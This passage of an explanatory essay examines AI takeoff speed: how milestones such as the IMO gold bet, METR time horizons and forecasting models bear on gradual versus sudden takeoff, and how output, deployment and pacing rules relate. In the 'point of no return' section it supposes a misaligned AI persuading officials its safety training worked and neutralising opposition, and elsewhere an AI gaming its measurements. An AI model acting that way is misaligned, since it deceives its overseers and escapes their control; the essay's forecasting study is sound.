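If the milestone hasn't arrived, the probability of the gradual path falls to a quarter. When it does arrive, only the ratio between the two chances matters, so 8% and 4% would also give two thirds.

Three such milestones would raise the probability of the gradual path to 8/9 if each were independent evidence, but they rarely are. A single improvement in training can let AI pass a mathematics test, a coding test and a science exam in the same month, and the three together are then little more evidence than one.

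The example also assumes that everyone knows when superintelligence will arrive. But an early milestone may mean that later ones will come early too, so the observer should also expect superintelligence sooner. Combined with the example's conclusion, this favours a gradual takeoff that finishes soon.

### Christiano and Yudkowsky

In 2021, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated how gradual AI takeoff would be. Christiano argued for a gradual takeoff on the grounds that a slightly worse version of a technology is usually easier to build than the technology itself, so if many people are trying, somebody will build the worse version first. AI that is mediocre at improving AI should therefore come before AI that is excellent at it. Companies compete hard for profitable ideas and would put the mediocre version to work, so he expected AI to change the economy visibly before superintelligence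 arrived.

Yudkowsky pointed to human evolution. Human and chimpanzee brains are biologically very similar, but only humans have travelled to the Moon, so a small improvement beyond some threshold may bring an enormous gain in ability. He also doubted that competition finds every good idea. A civilisation that failed to prepare for Covid-19 could overlook something important about intelligence until one project stumbled on it and left everyone else behind.

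Christiano gave the evolutionary argument some weight, but he noted that evolution selected for reproduction and only incidentally for intelligence. AI companies work directly on performance, so they are less likely to miss a huge gain.

Historical jumps in technology don't settle the question. AI Impacts studied 38 trends and found ten large, robust jumps, but its researchers had looked for trends that might contain them. One reader tried to correct for this and estimated that about 24% of technologies have such a jump. The AI researcher Rohin Shah thought a starting estimate of the chance of one in AI might be as low as 5%.

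Rapid, useful progress over a few years is compatible with both theories. Christiano's predicts it, and Yudkowsky's allows it because progress before the threshold can be fast or slow without affecting what happens after it.

### The Olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky wanted a disagreement that they could settle before the takeoff. They chose the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual contest in which school students try to solve six hard problems over two days. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) set out the terms of a bet on whether an AI built before the contest would win a gold medal, under the contest's time limits, in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano put the probability below 8% and Yudkowsky put it above 16%.

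Christiano gave a 4% chance to an AI solving the contest's hardest problem. He thought gold was more likely because contestants can sometimes win it by solving four of the six problems, and an easy set might come up in one of the four years AI had to try.

Both estimates look low now, but they were not unusual. In 2021, Metaculus forecasters gave AI about an 8% chance of meeting a similar challenge by 2025.

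In July 2025, AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores on the International Math Olympiad. Traders in the Manifold market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* had argued over whether an AI built after the contest could count, and Christiano had told them it could not. The market resolved to yes on 9 December, after Christiano confirmed the result.

He had written down in advance how losing would change his mind:

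- His probability of a hard takeoff, meaning a sudden one, would rise from 30% to 50%.
- His probability of transformative AI by 2040 would rise from 25% to about 40%. Transformative AI is AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution.

So Christiano expected an early milestone to move him toward a sudden takeoff, the opposite of what happens in the two-path example. Going from 30% to 50% means he thought an AI gold was 7/3 times as likely in a world heading for a hard takeoff as in any other. If his overall probability of an AI gold was 8%, he gave it about a 13% chance in a world heading for a hard takeoff and 6% in any other.

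He reasoned that a win would suggest that takeoff speed depends more on engineering effort and social facts than on steady scaling. He did not think the bet was much evidence about extrapolating trends or about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, since theorem proving had attracted little investment and had hardly any trend to extrapolate. In general, an early milestone supports a gradual takeoff if it follows a long period of visible improvement and a sudden takeoff if it doesn't, though a jump in a neglected field is weaker evidence of a sudden takeoff.

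The actual medal falls in between. Google DeepMind had reached silver-medal standard in 2024, and Christiano had said beforehand that a silver or bronze would not surprise him. He had also planned to change his mind less if AI won gold in only some years and could not solve the hardest problems. The 2025 systems solved five problems and missed the sixth.

Yudkowsky had given AI's success twice the probability that Christiano had, so Christiano gave him one bit of credit. If AI had failed, Christiano would have earned about an eighth of a bit, because he had put 92% on failure and Yudkowsky 84%. A reader objected that even one bit was far too much, since neither man had spent long on the question, and Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable not to update much. He also described the bet as mostly a test of his own intuition about a field he had never worked in.

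The events that would best separate Yudkowsky's theory from Christiano's come very late. Yudkowsky emphasised that they had settled on the Olympiad only after he had named several events that seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, including a $10 trillion training run and a world economy that doubles within four years before the world ends. Christiano was willing to bet on fast economic growth before 2045, but he saw that Yudkowsky could hardly win such a bet before that year unless the world was about to end.

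Since then, progress has been faster than nearly everybody expected. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow, and mostly only the heads of AI companies expected slightly too much. When people on both sides of an argument about takeoff underestimate progress, they have good reason to expect milestones sooner but much less reason to change their minds about the shape of takeoff.

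### Why a gradual takeoff can bring AGI closer

For any fixed difficulty of AGI, a gradual takeoff implies shorter timelines. If AGI is 20 years of purely human research away, and AI contributes nothing to that research until AGI exists, it arrives in 20 years. On a gradual path, AI starts to help earlier. It might double the speed of research once half the work is done, and quadruple it for the last quarter:

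10 / 1 + 5 / 2 + 5 / 4 = 13.75 years

AGI arrives more than six years sooner, although the amount of work has not changed.

Christiano made a similar point in 2018, arguing that AI would affect the world earlier and more strongly if the takeoff were slow. Yudkowsky found this framing disingenuous. He objected that people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect the large effects to come later in calendar time, even if they come earlier relative to superintelligence.

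Both statements can be true, because people disagree about how hard AGI is to build as well as about the shape of takeoff. Someone who thinks AGI needs 60 years of human research, with AI helping in the same proportions, would expect it in about 41 years. That is still about twice as long as the 20 years expected by someone who thinks AGI is easier and that AI won't help along the way. The argument shows how one person's beliefs about shape and date should fit together, but we can't use it to predict which beliefs go together across a group of people.

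It also explains why Raemon objects so strongly to calling a gradual takeoff "slow". In *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, he traces the confusion partly to Christiano, who popularised the term and happened to expect both a smoother takeoff and a later one. Raemon prefers "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard". One reader suggested separate terms for the takeoff ("rapid" or "gradual") and its start ("soon" or "late"). These allow all four combinations, and in the two-path example early milestones support "gradual and soon".

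### When early arrival goes with a fast takeoff

In the AI Futures Model, early arrival of the Superhuman Coder (SC) is associated with stronger acceleration afterward. The AI Futures Project found that later progress accelerated more strongly than in the *AI 2027* calculation in 35% of the simulations where the SC arrives in 2027, compared with 17% of all simulations.

These percentages imply that SC is about 2.6 times as likely to arrive in 2027 in a strongly accelerating simulation as in the others. SC arriving in 2027 would therefore be evidence for a fast takeoff, and slightly stronger evidence than in the first example, where the ratio was two to one.

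The correlation arises partly because some of the model's parameters make automation more powerful both before and after SC, so a simulation that draws high values for them reaches SC early and takes off quickly afterward. It also arises because the forecasters assumed that AI which improves quickly at coding tends to improve quickly at research taste. That assumption is reasonable, but the simulations can't provide independent evidence for it.

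Davidson's model also links early AGI to a fast takeoff, because a low compute requirement for AGI both brings it closer and leaves a smaller gap to cross.

To see how much the correlation matters, split each path in the first example into a version that ends soon and one that ends much later. The chances of seeing the early milestone in the table average 80% for the two gradual worlds and 40% for the two sudden ones, as before:

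| World | Chance that the milestone has arrived | Starting probability if speed and date are unrelated | Starting probability if sudden takeoffs tend to come soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual, soon | 95% | 25% | 5% |
| Gradual, late | 65% | 25% | 45% |
| Sudden, soon | 70% | 25% | 45% |
| Sudden, late | 10% | 25% | 5% |
| **Probability of gradual after the milestone** | | **67%** | **52%** |

Both observers give a gradual takeoff a 50% probability before seeing the same event. The observer who thinks that speed and date are unrelated raises that probability to two thirds, while the other barely changes it. If we lower the 65% to 50%, the second observer ends up favouring a sudden takeoff, at 54%. People who watch the same milestones can therefore draw opposite conclusions without making an arithmetic error.

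Kokotajlo helped build the AI Futures Model, but he isn't sure that its correlation is right. Part of him expects a late takeoff to be extremely fast, because enormous amounts of computing power will have accumulated by then. If companies own ten times as many chips when the crucial advance comes, they can run ten times as many copies of the new AI from the first day. He also expects that the first methods to cross the threshold will use computing power inefficiently, which would leave plenty of room for quick improvement. If this argument is right, sudden takeoffs tend to come late, and an early milestone is again evidence for a gradual takeoff.

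This question is unsettled, and it affects some forecasts based on today's pace. The AI Futures Project's rescaling of *AI 2027* and the simulations that Lifland and colleagues filtered by METR's estimate both build in a link between a fast early pace and a short takeoff.

### Rival views that predict the same present

In 2023, the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed a time-based scale for AGI. A one-minute AGI outperforms most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts get one minute per task. A one-hour AGI does the same when they get an hour, and so on. METR's 50% time horizon is less demanding and covers only software tasks, so AI should reach a given length on METR's scale much earlier than on Ngo's.

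Ngo and Kokotajlo compared their forecasts on this scale, which were 25 seconds and 100 seconds for 2025. Kokotajlo's median forecast for 2026 was 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes. He thought that AIs at that level would already be automating huge portions of AI research, so they would reach 10,000 seconds, or nearly three hours, in less than a year, and progress would be even faster after that.

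A reader asked what to look for in 2025 to tell the two views apart. Kokotajlo replied that they would not diverge strongly until "it's pretty much too late". Both would track how quickly the task length was growing. Ngo would assume the growth rate stayed about the same for years, while Kokotajlo would use it to estimate how long remained before progress "goes critical".

A gap between 25 and 100 seconds is also hard to measure, because it is only a factor of four and METR's error range for Claude Opus 4.6 covered a factor of twelve. It is still unclear whether AI has reached Kokotajlo's 33 minutes. METR measured a horizon of about five hours in January 2026, but on real work inside OpenAI the 80% horizon was about 12 minutes, and neither figure covers most cognitive tasks.

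Kokotajlo suggested tracking the speed of AI research to notice when automation began to accelerate it. His and Ngo's predictions about research speed diverge earlier than their predictions about milestones, which is one reason METR's assessment of Anthropic changed so many forecasts.

Researchers still disagreed in late November, when Patel (2026) hosted a conversation between Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. They were asked, in effect, for the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Erdil put it at around 20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50%. Erdil's estimate is equivalent to odds of one to four, so evidence four times as likely on Kokotajlo's view as on its rival would be enough to bring Erdil to 50%.

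Ordinary milestones are unlikely to show whether takeoff will be fast, because forecasters with very different timelines expect the same early progress. Erdil expects that within a year AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed, yet his median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo, who expects superintelligence in 2027, would also expect AI to reach both milestones on that schedule.

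### Christiano's forecast of November 2026

Christiano, who argued for the gradual view in 2021, now thinks superintelligence may be very close. He joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three.

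He based his reasoning more on a feedback mechanism than on any milestone. He thought full automation of AI research could easily take anywhere from several months to several years. After that, better AI would do better research, and he thought the evidence, though very uncertain, suggested that this feedback might be strong enough to overcome both diminishing returns and the shortage of computing power. In that case, six months could bring more algorithmic progress than the nearly ten years since researchers invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. That would require progress almost twenty times as fast as the average over that period.

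By November he was more worried. He told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that there was "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed without precautions. He was speaking as a private citizen, not for OpenAI.

*OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Christiano changed his view because AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month and METR had published its estimate for Anthropic. *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (Scott, 2026) describes a lecture in Toronto in which Christiano argued that October's advances in mathematics surpassed those of the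 previous decade. He asked what would happen if machine learning progressed the same way. He acknowledged that machine learning is messier than mathematics and depends more on computing power, but said it also attracts far more attention and investment because the companies are trying to automate it.

The surge in mathematical results could have come from either a smooth rise or a jump in AI's ability. A smooth rise would produce a sudden surge once AI passed the level at which many open problems become solvable. Counting theorems isn't enough to tell which happened. The difference matters for machine learning, where a surge of results would feed back into AI's own ability.

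Mowshowitz (2026) remarks in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that, apart from the timing, Christiano describes a world remarkably close to the one he might have described in 2016. If so, the milestones have mainly changed when he expects that world to arrive. Christiano told Patel it was urgent to find out whether AI that could overthrow the government was three, six or twelve months away.

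Mowshowitz draws a weaker conclusion from the same evidence. In his review of the revised forecasts, he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thinks many forecasters were catching up with what the companies had been saying for months, and he warns that small differences in acceleration can move the dates dramatically.

Christiano's one-in-three forecast requires AI research to become fully automated early enough in the year to leave time for the explosion, and the feedback must then be strong enough. If he gave each of these a 58% probability, the chance of both would be about a third. A year without superintelligence would therefore be weak evidence of how long the takeoff will last. If AI research had not become fully automated by then, the six-month takeoff he described would remain untested.

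## Where milestone intervals and real-world change come apart

The six-month takeoff that Christiano described would consist of research progress inside a few AI companies. Everyone else might see the results during those months, or only years later. Some researchers therefore prefer to measure a takeoff by its effects on the world.

### Output, AI's share of it, and physical technology

By Christiano's own test, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and fast otherwise. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, roughly six times today's rate of about 3%. A slow takeoff therefore includes a stage of very fast growth before growth becomes extreme.

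| Year | Growth on a gradual path | Growth on a sudden path |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3% |
| 2 | 20% | 3% |
| 3 | 30% | 3% |
| 4 | 40% | 10% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |
| **Total growth in years 1 to 4** | **140%** | **20%** |

Output doubles in year 5 on both of these made-up paths, but only the gradual path includes an earlier doubling over four years. AI could pass every capability milestone on the same dates on both paths. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* points out a third possibility, that output never doubles within a year.

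Baumann would instead track the share of economic activity that comes from autonomous AI. A reader of Barnett's list asked how anyone could measure this, since AI companies will earn little from AI if it becomes a cheap commodity. Suppose AI takes over 50% of the economy's work and does it at a hundredth of the old cost. If people buy the same things as before, AI accounts for 50% of the economy at the old prices but only about 1% at the new ones, which is below the 10% at which Baumann would start timing takeoff. Anyone using Baumann's measure has to choose which prices to use first, as Davidson did when he weighted tasks by what people earned in 2020.

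The yardstick that Cotra proposed in February 2026 counts the years of progress in physical technology that each calendar year brings. Its unit is the average pace of the last 20 years or so, and she uses it to distinguish three views:

| View | What happens after AI can do all the scientists' intellectual work |
|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | AI improves itself until it is vastly superhuman, which takes months. Physical technology changes little in that time, then advances by centuries within months, weeks or days. |
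| Slow takeoff | AI can only keep accelerating once it has also automated the physical production of AI. Physical technology speeds up earlier and more gradually, but the world is still unrecognisable within years. |
| No takeoff | Research goes modestly faster, or AI merely keeps it from slowing down. |

On the fast view, someone who watched only physical technology would notice almost nothing until AI was already far beyond human level. The yardstick would stay close to one year of progress per calendar year for most of the capability takeoff, then rise sharply.

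Cotra's number matters a great deal for the balance of power between countries. A country with a six-month lead in AI is one year ahead in technology if each calendar year brings two years of progress, and 200 years ahead if each brings 400. Cotra thinks a lead of centuries in weapons technology would probably let a country impose its will on all the others. Forethought expects that AI able to accelerate research could bring a century of technological progress in a few years. If it took four years, Cotra's number would be 25.

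### The point of no return

Kokotajlo thinks that forecasters rely too much on world output and should care instead about the point of no return, the time when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. This could come well before economic growth speeds up.

He argues that both events are delayed effects of AI's abilities, but that they may need different abilities and have different delays. Before the world economy can speed up, companies have to design new products, build factories and displace established competitors, and AI has to be cheaper than the workers it replaces. A single AI that costs a million dollars a day to run would be too expensive for most jobs, but it could still be the power behind a political faction. A misaligned AI might not need to seize power openly. It could be enough for it to persuade officials that its safety training had worked and that its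 critics were paranoid.

Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonialism. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, and anyone else would have found this very hard to reverse. But world economic growth did not pick up noticeably until around 1850. Christiano once compared a slow takeoff to the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. At that speed, the 150 years between conquest and growth would shrink to between 18 months and 15 years. Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on such analogies.

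He also describes two scenarios in which Christiano's test gives a misleading answer:

- **Years of warning, then a sudden economic jump.** Weaker AI is profitable, accidents have alarmed everyone and many companies have capable AI. But new technology takes years to spread, so growth later leaps from 3% to 300% a year. Christiano's test would class this as a fast takeoff.
- **Little warning, then gradual growth.** A government and a technology company pool their computers and build a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. It soon neutralises its opposition but is too expensive to transform the economy quickly. The test would class this as slow.

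The argument shows that the two dates can be far apart, but not which comes first. Kokotajlo accepts that growth could speed up years before the point of no return. He prefers to judge a takeoff by conditions leading up to that point, such as whether small failures provide warnings, whether many projects have advanced AI and whether people are worried about it. Those conditions are closer to what matters, but there is no obvious way to turn them into a number of months.

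### Capability without deployment

Very capable AI might also change the physical world only slowly. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate when AI will be self-sufficient, meaning that it could keep its power plants, mines and chip factories running and continue expanding even if every human died. Cotra thinks this will more likely than not happen within 10 years. Lee puts the chance at under 10% within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years.

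They disagree much less about AI's intelligence. According to Cotra, Lee wrote that he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive abilities within a decade, but he expected it to lack the physical bodies it would need. Two people can therefore expect much the same capability milestones but differ by about 40 years on when AI can manage without humans.

Lee's main evidence is how slowly working robots have spread. Six years before the debate, he saw small delivery robots carrying lunch around a university campus and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company behind them has grown a lot since, but they are still not everywhere. He expects humanoid robots to take 10 to 20 years to go from a good prototype to a hundred million or a billion affordable machines.

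Simple arithmetic gives a similar answer. If companies make 10,000 humanoid robots this year and double production every year, their combined output passes 100 million in the fourteenth year. If production doubles every six months instead, reaching that total takes between seven and eight years. Both estimates assume none of the robots break. Lee thinks repairs may be the harder problem, because a robot that has to go back to the factory every week isn't worth buying.

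He also doubts that AI would know enough. He thinks that if everyone in the chip industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, it could take the rest of us decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies have a strong incentive to train AI on this kind of unwritten knowledge, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could work out the rest by trial and error. She also thinks superintelligent AI might skip ordinary robots and develop tiny self-replicating machines, perhaps partly biological.

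That shortcut depends on how much trial and error it requires. Quinn (2026), in *sensor-actuator bandwidth is an undertheorized crux about takeoff dynamics*, notes that an AI testing a piece of code gets detailed error messages within milliseconds, whereas an AI testing a protein needs somebody to order it from a laboratory. A thousand tests in a row take about 17 minutes at one second each, but 19 years at one week each. Running tests side by side would help, except where each test depends on the result of the last. For AI to go from human level to advanced nanotechnology almost at once, it would have to get the technology right on nearly the first try.

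A shortage of robots casts more doubt on forecasts of explosive growth than on Kokotajlo's argument. Lee himself accepts that AI could in theory run a society a decade or more before robots can do everything, if people wore cameras and earpieces and followed its instructions, though he hopes nobody would put up with it.

Deployment can be slow even when it doesn't require robots. Narayanan, a computer scientist who is sceptical of an intelligence explosion, points to software engineering, where AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies. These companies release software moderately faster than before, but it is unclear how much users have gained. He predicts that AI could automate every well-defined task in most office jobs without causing an abrupt change, because people would still do the essential but hard-to-specify work between those tasks.

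He grants that the precedent may not hold. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled is some evidence against extending the precedent to AI research, at least if AI caused most of the doubling.

### Abilities that are hard to check

Milestones and real-world effects diverge partly because of how developers choose what to measure. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* argues that the easier a task is to turn into a benchmark, the less it tends to resemble complex professional work. OpenAI tried to address this with GDPval, a benchmark of realistic tasks from a wide range of jobs, which hundreds of experts helped build. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) still argues that benchmarks are a fundamentally flawed way to anticipate when AI will be able to do people's jobs.

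People who expect superintelligence soon can accept this criticism. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) repeats his forecast of superintelligence by 2030, but thinks it is "totally wrong" to conclude that GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work. He has argued for a year and a half that today's models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result.

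Uneven ability affects some milestones far more than others. An AI can pass a coding milestone even if it is bad at everything else. But TED-AI has to match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, so its date depends on whichever important skill improves most slowly, and that skill may be hard to test.

A model by ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, estimates how much difference this could make. It adapts the AI Futures Project's November forecast and divides AI research into three steps:

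1. Researchers or AIs run small experiments, and their judgment determines how good the experiments are.
2. They try the best result at full scale. *Transfer* is the share of the improvement that still appears in the measurements there.
3. The improvement may or may not make the AI better at what people actually want from it. *Validity* is how well the measurements reflect that real value.

Suppose transfer is 80%, validity is 50%, and the two multiply. A 10-point improvement in a small experiment then yields 4 points of real value. Perfect transfer would raise this to 5 points, and only better validity could raise it further.

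AI can practise judging transfer, because the large-scale run shows whether a prediction was right. Judging validity is much harder to practise, because an AI that has learned to game the measurements can score well, and it may take real-world use to discover this. In the baseline scenario, AI's judgment about transfer therefore improves by 3 standard deviations per year of progress at the 2025 pace, as in the AI Futures Project's model, while its judgment about validity improves by only 0.5.

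| Improvement in judgment about validity, per year of progress at the 2025 pace | Predicted date of TED-AI |
|---|---|
| 3 standard deviations | June 2027 |
| 0.5 standard deviations | February 2029 |

The slower rate delays TED-AI by 20 months. This makes the wait from the post's publication in November 2026 about four times as long, although validity improves at only a sixth of the speed. The wait grows less than sixfold because the model measures improvement per year of progress at the 2025 pace. If AI research runs at four times that pace, AI gains half a standard deviation every three months instead of every twelve, so acceleration elsewhere speeds up the slow skill too. The takeoff still lasts only about a year and a half.

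The result depends on the figure of 0.5, an assumption about something researchers have hardly measured. The best available evidence concerns the other kind of judgment. Lifland and colleagues mention early results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans at research taste, but on tasks whose answers the evaluators could check. An AI could do very well on those tasks and still be poor at telling whether a better score means a better model.

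In the same update, Halstead raised the related possibility that progress towards the Automated Coder (AC) will come to depend on whether AI reasons soundly and does what its users intend, and that these qualities will improve more slowly than its technical skill. A company can't do without its programmers if somebody has to check everything the AI reports.

Slow deployment could also hold back AI capabilities. The *AI Takeoff* post quotes the writer Tom Reed, who argues that in most fields other than coding, developers will get the data they need for superintelligence only by deploying AI throughout the economy. If he is right, AI capabilities cannot get far ahead of AI's effects on the world.

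### Hidden models, late recognition and deliberate delay

A milestone's date is the first time any AI achieves it, which will probably happen inside a company. Suppose a company has an AC in January 2028 and superintelligence in January 2029, and releases the first after six months and the second after one month. Outsiders then see an interval of seven months, from July 2028 to February 2029, instead of the true twelve. If the company waited equally long to release each model, outsiders would get the right interval but learn of each milestone late. If it never released the second, they might never be able to date the end of the takeoff.

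The gap between public and internal models is already large enough to affect how forecasters grade predictions. When Lifland and colleagues graded *AI 2027* in August, they estimated separately how much public and internal models were speeding up research, instead of using one number for both as they had before.

People can also fail to recognise a milestone despite public evidence of it. Three months before METR published its estimate for Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues, who forecast AI progress for a living, considered such a large contribution from AI very unlikely. They learned of the acceleration about a year after the start of the period in which METR found it, although Mowshowitz thinks they should have noticed it from the companies' own statements. Narayanan suspects that such delays are hard to avoid, because productivity gains are obvious immediately but real scientific progress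 becomes clear only in hindsight.

Late recognition cuts into the time available to respond:

time to respond = milestone interval − delay in recognising the first milestone

If governments take six months to accept that a takeoff has started, they have eight months left to act in a 14-month takeoff, but a five-month takeoff ends before they begin to act.

Finally, companies or governments may slow AI down on purpose. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued for this so that work on preventing risks could keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (end of November 2026), he set out principles for legislation, including that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future models. Anthropic itself would try a 14-day version.

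Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how far such measures would push back the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) and TED-AI:

| Measure | Median delay to SAR | Median delay to TED-AI |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days throughout the takeoff | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

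The first row shows a generous case, in which the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Delaying a single pretraining run by six weeks would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Research continues while the run is on hold, so the company can start it with better methods. The waiting period applies to each new model, and the delays add up.

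In both rows, TED-AI is delayed more than SAR, so these rules would postpone the start of the interval and also lengthen it. An observer who saw only the dates might conclude that the technology was harder to develop than expected.

### Forecasts that assume no slowdown

The AI Futures Project avoids this confusion by making its forecasts conditional on development going as fast as technically feasible. The forecasters concluded that this was more informative than guessing how likely various slowdowns were.

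To see why, suppose a forecaster thinks that TED-AI has a 50% chance of arriving before 2028 if nobody slows down. There is also a 40% chance of a slowdown that would certainly delay it beyond that date. The unconditional forecast is

0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0% = 30%

Someone who saw only the 30% could not tell whether the forecaster doubted the technology or expected strict laws. A legislator who thought it meant AI was progressing slowly might vote against the laws that had lowered it. With the 50%, the legislator knows what to expect without a law and can estimate the effect of passing one. Lifland's table of delays relies on this kind of baseline, and the group says it can also predict the effect of limits on computing power by simulating the leading company's training runs.

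The condition makes the forecasts less useful for other purposes. A business deciding when to retrain its staff needs to know when AI will actually arrive, so it has to add its own estimate of any slowdown. The condition also makes the forecasts harder to check. If TED-AI has not arrived by 2028 and Anthropic has been observing waiting periods, the forecasters can reasonably claim that their condition was not met. Scoring the forecasts fairly would require estimating how much earlier TED-AI would have arrived without the waiting periods, probably with a model like the one the forecasters used.

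Most of the technical uncertainty also remains when politics is set aside. In the August forecasts for AC, which were all conditional, Kokotajlo's 10th to 90th percentile range was January 2027 to April 2030, and Lifland's was June 2027 to October 2070.

### Which measure suits which decision

Safety researchers mainly need to know the interval between capability milestones inside the leading company, because a dangerous AI could cause harm before anyone releases it. The no-slowdown version shows how much extra time they would need. If they need five years to learn how to align superintelligence and the takeoff would last 18 months without a slowdown, they are three and a half years short. The longer waiting period in Lifland's table would provide at most five months of that. Lifland thinks many years of slowdown are needed, and that this probably requires an agreement with China.

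Regulators also need to know when companies reach milestones internally, but they usually can't find out. Amodei proposes that companies assess the risks whenever they begin to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and that they give outside evaluators roughly the same access as an employee. Lifland supports both proposals, which would also make milestones easier to date. Narayanan would aim regulation at the point where AI builds its own successors without human involvement, which he considers a more practical target than thresholds for computing power, superintelligence or harm. World output would help little with any of these rules because it might not change until long after a regulator needed to act.

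Cotra's measure is more useful for defence planning and arms control than output or a milestone date, because it indicates how quickly a lead in AI becomes a lead in weapons. It is also relevant to how quickly governments would have to agree on controls for new weapons of mass destruction, one of the challenges on Forethought's list.

Labour policy depends most on deployment. A government that planned its unemployment insurance around when TED-AI arrives might act years too early for electricians, whose work is partly physical, and too late for translators, whom AI could replace long before it matches experts at everything else. It would do better to apply Baumann's measure to each occupation and track how much of the paid work AI is doing.
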